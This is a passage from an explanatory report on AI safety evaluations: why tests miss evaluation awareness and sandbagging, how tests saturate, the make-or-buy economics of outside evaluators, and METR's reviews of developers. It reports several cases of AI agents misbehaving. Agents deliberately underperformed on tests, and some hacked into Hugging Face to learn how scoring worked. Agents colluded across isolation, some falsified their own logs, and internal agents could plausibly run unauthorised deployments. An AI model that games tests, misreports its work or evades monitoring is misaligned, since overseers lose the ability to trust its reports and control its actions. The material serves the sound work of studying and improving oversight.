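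Believing that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The models might have behaved better in a setting they took to be real. But Anthropic can't dismiss those runs, because Mythos 5 also wrongly called its surroundings a simulation during the real incident. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the size and direction of the effect of awareness varied from model to model, so a developer would have to measure it on its own agent rather than use a correction calculated for another.

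### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a set of questions and letting it discover that a high score will have an undesirable consequence, such as losing its abilities and having its release cancelled. At the end of capability training, the model that became o3 underperformed on purpose in 1.7% of runs. After further training meant to make it safe, the released o3 did so in 10.8% of runs.

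OpenAI also ran a version in which a *low* score would block release. The model's awareness of being evaluated rose significantly over capability training when a high score would block release, but not when a low score would. The increase seems to have depended on what the model would lose by doing well.

Occasional sandbagging has a limited effect on a capability test. If a model that can answer 60% of the questions deliberately fails all of them in 10.8% of runs, its average falls to about 54%, and its better runs still show what it can do. If a model underperforms by the same amount in every run, comparing the runs won't reveal its full ability. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can underperform strategically without being detected, even by specialised monitors. OpenAI had prompted the model to underperform, so the finding is evidence that it can do this, not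 that it tends to.

The coding agent could sandbag without making the kind of false report its developer counts. If it writes a poor fix on purpose, runs the tests and truthfully reports that they failed, its report will match the log.

### Tests that every new model passes

A test is *saturated* when new models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers often use a model's failure on these tests to argue that it is safe. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument and doesn't know how much more the model can do.

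In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found in its review that the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer.

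Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify. METR thought this could push people towards reassuring replies, but it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because there were no credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

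Safety tests can also saturate when every model gets a perfect score, which can hide large differences in how the models perform on other tests. The eight production models that all scored a perfect 0% in the simulated attack on Hugging Face ranged from 12% to 82% in Anthropic's hacking exercise. Developers therefore have to keep writing new scenarios. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that newer models had improved on its older blackmail tests, but new scenarios exposed four other kinds of failure.

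### Sensitivity to settings

Evaluators choose what counts as a correct answer, where to set thresholds and how long a model may reason, and each choice can change the result even when the model stays the same. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) saved the output of two systems that extract facts from documents and marked it against two official answer keys. They measured the gap between each system's score on facts stated within one sentence and its score on facts spread over several. The first system's gap was 0.031 larger than the second's with the original key, but 0.005 smaller with a corrected key, a difference too small to distinguish from a tie. Of the 13 reversals the study found across its comparisons, 10 came from the choice of threshold.

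These were language-processing systems, not safety tests, but a developer testing the coding agent faces the same kind of choice. Suppose that in 3,000 runs the agent claims that the tests passed twice when it ran none and six times when it ran only some. The observed rate is 0.7 per 1,000 runs if only the first kind counts as a false report, and 2.7 if both do. A developer that picks the definition after seeing the results can choose whether its agent falls above or below the limit. Fixing the definition first and then publishing the rate under each reasonable alternative would be more convincing.

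### Models and software that change after the test

A test result describes one version of a model, and behaviour can change a great deal between versions. In the months between the end of capability training and release, o3's log falsification almost disappeared while its sandbagging increased sixfold. An evaluator who tested only the earlier version would have overestimated the released model's log falsification and underestimated its sandbagging.

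Developers can also miss the effect of a training change when they make it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. A later comparison rated biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The released model averaged 4.1, while a version trained with a wider set of alignment exercises averaged about 2.8.

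Some updates are more likely than others to make an old test result obsolete. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in which a model could score well by doing something the task's author didn't intend. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models did this, while letting them reason for longer increased it only slightly. If a developer gives its coding agent more of this training, the agent's old false-report rate is therefore probably out of date.

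The software around a model also changes. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic sometimes updates the filters in its monitoring system without measuring how many problems the new ones catch. Even a slower test server could affect the coding agent, because more of its test runs would time out and leave it with nothing to report. Test results, and contracts that rely on them, need to specify the versions of the model, its tools and its monitor.

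### Which properties can current tests track?

These failures affect some properties more than others. The ranking below, from best to worst, is a judgement because it draws on separate studies that don't measure all five kinds of property on one scale.

| Kind of property | How well current tests track it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do short tasks with checkable answers | Well, as a minimum | A program can mark the answers; o3 never stated awareness of an alignment test on capability tests |
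| How well a safeguard catches known failures | Fairly well | Anthropic's training monitors reliably caught about 90% of known cases of reward hacking |
| Open and fairly common tendencies | Fairly well, with human review | Treutlein and colleagues' audit found three out of three overt saboteurs |
| Tendencies that appear only in long or unusual tasks | Poorly | Pre-release tests missed the failures that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 |
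| Concealed tendencies | Worst | OpenAI can't tell whether o3 stopped metagaming or stopped stating it |

Evaluators test capabilities first because a model that completes a task has proved that it can. Failing the task is weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers may not have drawn out its full ability or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). UK AISI also judges that testing whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the chance is significantly harder than testing what it can do.

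Safeguards rank second, but only for failures already on record, because evaluators can replay those and count how many the safeguard catches. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents. Monitors it had recently built to detect sandbox escapes caught them reliably, but a more general monitor that reviews activity afterwards would probably have missed the incident involving Mythos 5.

Tendencies that a model does not hide are easy to find when they are common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they tested exploited flaws in its instructions in most of eight settings. The sabotage audit caught all three saboteurs, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time, and these three did nothing to avoid detection.

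The coding agent's false reports fall into several of these categories. When the agent claims to have run tests that it didn't run, the log shows no test run, so evaluators can measure this about as well as any tendency. It is harder to measure how often this happens on jobs that last for days, and hardest to measure how often the agent does deliberately poor work and presents it as its best.

### Testing during training and watching deployed use

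One remedy is to test *checkpoints*, which are versions of the model saved during training, as well as the finished model. A tendency may show up in tests halfway through training and later stop showing up, either because the model has lost it or because its reasoning no longer mentions it. Testing checkpoints can also help identify what caused a tendency. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* followed an openly published model and found that it said more often that it might be in a test when it learned from example answers, partly because those answers already contained such remarks. The remarks became more frequent again during reinforcement learning, for reasons that remain unclear.

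Charnock and colleagues think developers could give outsiders access to checkpoints fairly easily, because the tests can run alongside training without delaying release. Inspecting the training data and methods would be harder, since these are commercially sensitive and few outsiders have the necessary expertise. A checkpoint result doesn't establish how the released model will behave, because the model may change before release, as o3 did. And if a developer trains a model to stop showing signs of awareness, the model may just get better at avoiding detection. OpenAI is therefore checking new detection methods against models' written reasoning while models still produce it.

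Other researchers try to reduce models' awareness of being tested during the test itself. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluators should report which kinds of awareness appear rather than aim to lower the overall rate, because different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internal workings because awareness increasingly affects tests that observe only output. Apollo has an interest in this as an evaluator that would get the access, but the argument is sound for awareness that models don't state. The methods are still immature. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity after the incident, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

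Monitoring models in deployment avoids the need to build a realistic test, because the tasks are real. Models also seem to reason about oversight much less in deployment than in tests. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses, although these figures come from different models and include only what the models wrote down.

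OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the failures it reported in July. It turned those failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI found that improving the model on these tests also made it safer in real use, which is direct evidence that the tests were valid. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

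Monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August, in transcripts that the first search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

Releasing the coding agent would quickly give its developer the thousands of tasks it needs, but some customers would receive the false reports the developer is trying to count. If false reports occurred at the limit of 1 in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 3,000 real tasks would produce about three, and a full release handling a million tasks a month would produce about 1,000 each month. A small first release limits that harm but gives rare failures fewer chances to appear before the developer expands access.

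## When is it cheaper to buy an evaluation than to run it in-house?

The developer of the coding agent needs thousands of test runs and people to check the results, and it needs them again after each important update. It can employ its own testers or pay an outside evaluator. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision and have studied it since the 1930s. Companies face the same choice over machine parts and legal advice.

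### Why companies do some work themselves

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production through prices, because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each deal. An employer avoids much of this by making one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But managing work inside a firm is costly too, and managers tend to make more mistakes as they take on more. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it would cost as much as using the market or leaving the work to another firm.

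Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods, because the buyer of a service often wants to settle the details later. This is true of evaluation: in January, the developer can't specify all the tests it will want in June, since they depend on what the next version of the agent does. It can tell an employee to put the false-report test aside and look into a strange log, but an outside evaluator might reasonably ask for a new contract.

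*Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) examines which transactions belong inside a firm. If transaction costs are negligible, buying is normally cheaper, because a supplier with many customers works on a larger scale and can balance one customer's busy periods against another's quiet ones. Transaction costs depend on how much the supplier must invest in things that are useful to only one buyer, how uncertain the future is, and how often the transaction recurs.

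Williamson considered the investment condition probably the most important. An evaluator can use the same set of virology questions on any company's model. But if it spends months learning how one developer monitors its agents, it can't sell much of that knowledge elsewhere. The developer would also have to train any replacement from scratch, so each side can press the other for better terms. An evaluator with only one customer for its work also loses the advantage of scale.

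Much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Williamson cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new light bulb-blowing machine in Hungary fail for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked in Germany. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they try to repeat a developer's test. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, evaluators may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and these are often difficult to get.

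Uncertainty matters little when a developer can easily switch evaluators, but when developer and evaluator depend on each other, it leaves more gaps in the contract and more to argue about. How often the work recurs determines whether special arrangements will repay their cost. Williamson expected firms to do highly specialised, recurring work themselves. For occasional specialised work, he expected them to use a contract and let an independent expert help settle disputes, as architects do on building projects. On this reasoning, a developer would run the monthly check of its own training system in-house but might hire outsiders to investigate a rare, serious incident. Williamson also expected firms to buy more as an industry matures and uncertainty falls. AI evaluation is far from mature, which for now strengthens the case for doing the most specialised work in-house.

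### Measuring once instead of many times

Barzel (1982) argued in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* that measurement can determine how people organise a trade. In one of his examples, a shopper wants oranges for juice but can't see how much juice each one holds. If a shop sells mixed oranges at a single price, shoppers will pick through them. A shopper who wants only the best quarter has to inspect about four oranges for each one bought, and the next shopper will inspect many of the same oranges again. If the seller instead measures each orange once and sorts them just finely enough to make picking through them pointless, shoppers don't have to repeat the work. That lowers the total cost, so competition pushes sellers to do the sorting, as long as buyers trust them to do it honestly.

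Barzel used the same idea to explain where one firm ends and another begins. Separate firms trade at points where output is easy to measure, while a single firm tends to carry out successive steps when the output between them is hard to measure. A buyer can also monitor how the supplier does the work. Barzel mentions that airlines sent engineers to inspect their aircraft while Boeing was still building them.

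A developer has a reason to keep an evaluation in-house when its quality is hard to check. Suppose the developer buys an evaluation that finds no false reports in 3,000 runs. It can't tell from the evaluator's write-up alone whether the tasks were realistic or whether the grader misses half of all false reports. To find out, it would have to study the logs or repeat some of the work, and so pay for part of the evaluation twice.

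Outsiders have the same difficulty with the developer's own tests. Embedded evaluators can watch the testing for them, roughly as the airlines' engineers did at Boeing.

### A rule for comparing the costs

Suppose that creating a test costs *F*, and that *k* developers share this cost equally if an outside evaluator creates it. Each developer uses the test for *r* rounds. Each round with an outsider adds an access cost, *a*. Arranging the contract costs *t*, and the expected loss from leaks is *L*. If running the test costs the same inside and outside, a developer saves money by buying when

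*F*(1 − 1/*k*) > *ra* + *t* + *L*

Buying an evaluation is cheaper than running it in-house when the part of the design cost that other developers pay is larger than the total cost that working with an outsider adds.

If four developers share a test that costs $2 million to create, each saves $1.5 million in design costs by buying it instead of creating its own. Subtracting $150,000 for contracting and an expected loss of $200,000 from leaks leaves $1.15 million of those savings to cover access. If access costs $100,000 a round, buying is cheaper for up to 11 rounds. For a developer that tests monthly for a year, creating its own test would cost slightly less.

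| Developers sharing the test | Saving on design for each | Rounds for which buying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | None |
| 2 | $1 million | Up to 6 |
| 4 | $1.5 million | Up to 11 |
| 10 | $1.8 million | Up to 14 |
| Very many | Nearly $2 million | Up to 16 |

At these costs, buying is never cheaper when only one developer will use the test. The developer needs another reason to buy, such as expertise it lacks or assurance for people outside the company. In the example, a single round with an outside evaluator costs $450,000 more than the same work in-house, which would be worth paying if an independent result brought in a customer worth $500,000 in profit. UK AISI says independent evaluators also have the benefit of being able to choose which risks to examine without a conflict of interest.

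Only the rounds run before the test stops being useful count in the comparison. If models saturate it after four rounds, or its tasks leak into training data, everyone has to pay for a new one. Short-lived tests are therefore better candidates for sharing, as long as the contract can carry over to the next test.

Cheap test design, by contrast, weakens the case for buying. Writing the coding agent's 3,000 tasks by hand would cost nearly $1.3 million, and if four developers shared them, buying would be cheaper for up to 6 rounds. Generating the tasks automatically would cost about $29,000, and sharing them would save each developer less than $22,000, which wouldn't cover the cost of the contract. As models get better at writing tests, developers will have less reason to buy tests to save money. Coase made a similar point about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending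 on whether it cut the cost of managing work more than the cost of using the market.

The rule assumes that the evaluator charges only what the work costs. If the evaluator added 20% to the developer's $500,000 share of the design cost, buying would be cheaper for 10 rounds instead of 11. The rule also assumes that sharing doesn't damage the test. Barzel observed that when buyers judge apples by their colour, growers will spend money on making them redder without making them taste better. Developers could similarly train their models on a test that everyone uses. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi of the technology company Cisco suggests such training as one explanation if every model scores 95% on a benchmark. An outside evaluator can keep its questions private, but the developer's servers still receive them during the test. OpenAI has therefore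 offered some evaluators an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data.

### What it costs to let evaluators in

The dollar figures in the example are illustrative. No published study seems to compare the cost of the same safety evaluation done inside and outside a developer. Such a study would have to count the developer's staff time and any delay to the release as well as the evaluator's bill, and companies rarely publish either.

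According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer that hosts evaluators may have to vet them, give them company-managed devices, set up supervised workspaces and escort them around sensitive areas. Engineers, lawyers, managers and security staff may all have to give time throughout the visit. At $119 an hour, an access cost of $100,000 pays for about 840 hours of their time, or five people for about four weeks. Much of the work resembles what companies already do for new employees, so Charnock and colleagues expect the value of finding important risks to outweigh the cost substantially, though they don't put a figure on either.

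Testing through an API needs far less of this. If access cost $10,000 a round instead of $100,000, buying the $2 million test would be cheaper for up to 115 rounds. But some systems are hard to test remotely. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues note that these systems change constantly, so keeping the copy accurate might be more trouble than hosting the evaluators.

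The expected loss from leaks is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1% chance of losing $20 million gives the $200,000 in the example. If the evaluators could see training methods worth $500 million to a competitor, the expected loss at the same 1% chance would be $5 million. That is more than the whole test costs, so buying could never be cheaper, however many developers shared the cost of the test. On-site work can reduce the risk, because remote access may require the developer to send credentials over the internet, where attackers could steal them. But the escorts and supervised rooms that make on-site work safer make each round more expensive.

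Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. A year later, Charnock and colleagues warned that evaluators might have to move staff from pre-release testing and research to embedded work. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

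A shortage of evaluators can raise prices and also make developers wait. Suppose the developer waits three weeks each round for an evaluator, and each week of delay costs it $100,000. The access cost rises from $100,000 to $400,000 a round, and buying is cheaper for only 2 rounds instead of 11. Developers may shorten the test instead of waiting. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and its usage limits prevent them from running large evaluations.

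### Many customers who want the same fact

The comparison so far includes only the developer's costs. Customers also spend money on testing, and each may repeat the developer's work if they don't trust the result.

Suppose 50 companies are thinking of buying the coding agent, and each runs 3,000 tasks and has experts check the reports that an automated grader flags. Each test costs $12,500, so together they spend $625,000 to learn roughly the same thing. One trusted evaluator could run the test once for $12,500. Even if access, contracting and expected leaks added $450,000, the total would be $462,500, so the shared test would break even at 37 customers. If experts had to check every run, each test would cost $600,000, and sharing one would be cheaper with only two customers. An evaluator that tested only the public version of the agent, as the customers do, could avoid most of the access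 costs and leak risks.

The duplication can grow when suppliers build on one another's products. Suppose a bank buys software from a firm whose programmers use the agent. The bank can't easily tell from the finished software whether anyone ran the tests, so it wants to check both the agent and the firm's review. The firm could share its findings about the agent, but it would gain by making them look good. According to Barzel, this is why successive steps that are hard to measure tend to end up inside one firm. A trusted evaluation of the agent would give the bank another way to avoid repeating the firm's checks.

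Repeated testing wastes money when buyers care about the same qualities but is efficient when they care about different ones, according to *Measurement As a Contracting Problem*, Clemson Economics' lecture notes on Barzel. For example, a bank whose software uses an old programming language would learn something from its own test that a general test might miss.

Repeated tests of an AI agent can add information because each run is a new observation. If all 50 customers found no false reports and pooled their results, they would have 150,000 clean runs, enough to show that the rate of false reports is below about 1 in 50,000 if the runs were independent. If they don't share their results, they gain nothing from each other's runs. Separate tests can also protect against a bad method, since a single evaluator trusted by all 50 customers would mislead them all if it used unrealistic tasks.

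### Sorting real evaluations

Tests of biological knowledge are good ones to buy. OpenAI has used the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that can reuse the questions on other companies' models. Experts in biological weapons are rare, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that outside help is especially useful where developers lack specialised or classified knowledge. Access costs more when evaluators need a version of the model without its safeguards, but they don't need to see how the developer trained it.

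Human baselines, which measure how well people do the same tasks, are even easier to share. The people never use the model, so the developer reveals nothing and pays no access costs. The 24 experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study made attempts worth about $219,000 in total. If four developers shared a baseline of that size, each would save about $164,000, slightly more than the $150,000 contract in the example. If two shared it, each would save about $110,000, less than the cost of the contract. A standard contract would make sharing much more attractive.

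Hacking tests can be expensive to design because models already do well on the existing ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal would have to buy information about them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against buyers that include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, so developers have a strong reason to share them. But each developer that used them would add to the risk of a leak, and they would lose much of their value as a test once they became public. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would avoid the purchase but put other people's systems at risk.

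It is harder to justify buying checks during training. Weekly tests over six months would take 26 rounds, and at $100,000 a round, access alone would cost $2.6 million, more than the $2 million test itself. If the evaluator could test each checkpoint through an API for $10,000 a round, a test shared by four developers would still be cheaper to buy. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues for testing during training because a capable misaligned model could do harm then or during internal testing, before any release.

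| Evaluation | Can developers share the design? | Access an outsider needs | Likely cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Yes | API, perhaps with safeguards off | Buy |
| Human baselines | Yes | None | Buy, if several developers share |
| Hacking test with unpublished vulnerabilities | Yes, while they stay secret | API and a secure test environment | Buy, if leaks are unlikely |
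| False-report test with generated tasks | Yes, but it saves little | API | In-house |
| Weekly checks during training | Sometimes | API or deeper | In-house, unless an API is enough and the test is shared |
| Test of a developer's own monitoring system | Very little | On-site | In-house |

The table considers only cost. The last row in particular covers work where outsiders may provide valuable assurance even though they cost more.

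### The Oxford criteria

Governments have to consider more than the developer's costs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, compares four options. In the first three, a government body develops the evaluation itself, develops it jointly with contractors, or funds others to develop it. In the fourth, the AI company develops it. AI companies can also fund outside developers.

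The memo's abstract promises nine criteria for choosing between them, but its text numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise needed to understand it
- whether the work involves classified or otherwise sensitive information
- how urgently someone needs the evaluation
- how well the developer's incentives match the aim of preventing harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it needs
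- what it costs to develop
- the technical skill it requires
- how easily others can verify that the evaluation works

Thurnherr and colleagues choose who should develop an evaluation in two steps. They first ask who is capable of developing it. Among those candidates, they look for the fastest or most efficient one that is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk. If that candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could detect a faulty evaluation, and how long that would take.

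They recommend that government bodies test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because such a test may need classified information and deep access. To study whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop evaluations that others can verify. They expect such a study to be fairly cheap to develop because it needs no lengthy technical work. It could still be expensive to run, since it has to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

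The claim that development by AI companies is cost-effective is made without figures. It may well be right, since companies already have the models and the experts. Under the cost rule, though, the answer depends heavily on how many companies would otherwise pay to create the same test.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses ideas from transaction-cost economics to examine nine auditing systems in other industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and the information was sensitive, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did more where there were many products or companies to check, as with radio devices and company accounts. The study didn't measure which arrangements are most effective.

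Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the AI tests that involve the most serious risks and the deepest access, and supervise a private market for more standard tests. They estimate that one such high-risk test could need up to a dozen people for a single threat, and that a public body in a place the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff. They based this rough estimate on a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Building that capacity would take time and might draw on the same small pool of experts that private evaluators need.

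### The case for keeping the work inside

In-house staff know which logs are incomplete and which odd results come from a broken server. The Frontier Model Forum cites this knowledge as a reason why outside assessments can't replace internal ones. Its members have an interest in controlling their own testing, but the point is sound. Outsiders can learn some of this context by asking. During their six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research asked how the company had assembled the data they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Answering such questions takes up staff time, which is part of the access cost. Familiarity can also hide mistakes. The Forum acknowledges in the same report that outsiders who repeat a test often find errors in how the developer ran it, or discover that small changes to the prompts alter the result.

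In-house work is also faster, especially when a new risk appears and no contract is in place. Thurnherr and colleagues agree that urgent evaluations should go to whoever can develop them soonest. A standing agreement would remove much of this advantage, because evaluators who already work with a developer have legal terms and system access in place when an incident happens and don't have to learn the systems first.

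Secrecy is harder to dismiss. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. Charnock and colleagues point out that embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work. They suggest limiting what evaluators can open, logging what they do, and checking any material before it leaves the building. Contracts could also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for some time afterwards, just as US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. If the restrictions were strong enough, evaluators might pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. But such restrictions could worsen the shortage of evaluators, who have plenty of other offers.

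Longpre sees in-house and outside testing as complementary, partly because outsiders include doctors, lawyers and users around the world whose knowledge no single company has on staff. A developer can also do most of the work itself and pay outsiders only to check it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outside assessors more often replicate selected results than whole evaluations, focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

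For the coding agent, the developer could run the full 3,000 tasks and pay an outsider to run 300 new ones. If the agent's true rate of false reports were 10 in 1,000, ten times the limit, the outsider would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false report. If the rate were 2 in 1,000, the chance would be only 45%. The smaller test would expose a badly wrong claim at a tenth of the running cost, but it would often miss an agent that slightly exceeds the limit.

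## What have outside evaluators found that developers missed, and the reverse?

Outside reviewers can find mistakes without running any tests. Between August and October 2025, METR examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Training pressure of this kind may teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company looked again when METR asked for details, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. Anthropic's staff already had the information they needed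 to catch the mistake, but they caught it only because METR followed up.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

For that review, METR read the full report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and some raw test data. It could also question staff, but it managed to interview only one employee separately to check the company's answers. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far training had scaled up between models.

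METR raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in an early version of its review. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad aims, or to recognise a test, without writing anything about it. That would weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were so limited.

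METR reached similar verdicts on two later reports about Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. In May, METR criticised the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Both verdicts relied partly on the model's record in public use, which did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

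All three reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion but weakened the argument for it. This matters most for later, more capable models because their developers will rely more on the alignment tests that METR doubted.

### Studies of AI use inside companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave it access to raw chains of thought and private information on how they used and monitored the agents. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such a deployment highly robust against security measures.

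No single company could have made this assessment, because each knows only its own agents. What the companies learned about themselves is less clear. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the public report makes it hard to judge which of the four had the most to fix. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators have also found weaknesses in a developer's internal monitoring that its staff had not known about.

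METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development mostly confirmed what the company had already said. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

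METR also assessed informal polls that Anthropic's staff might have taken too seriously. In these polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's own team disagreed over parts of the analysis.

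Readers can't settle those disagreements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

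OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

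The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, whereas The Decoder had described their goal as stealing the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. Many agents also had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs have this problem. Protecting the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to cheat.

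Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. This is a problem for anyone testing the coding agent, because it could make a false report look true by altering the log.

The investigators also obtained better evidence than OpenAI had first given them. OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents wrote them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity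 on the board.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including some errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the agent analysing it did not make clear that the description was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

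The computing cost about $300 per transcript, roughly 50% more than the $198 expert check in the coding-agent example. These transcripts were far longer, but the comparison suggests that using AI to read logs can be expensive, even when the result is unreliable.

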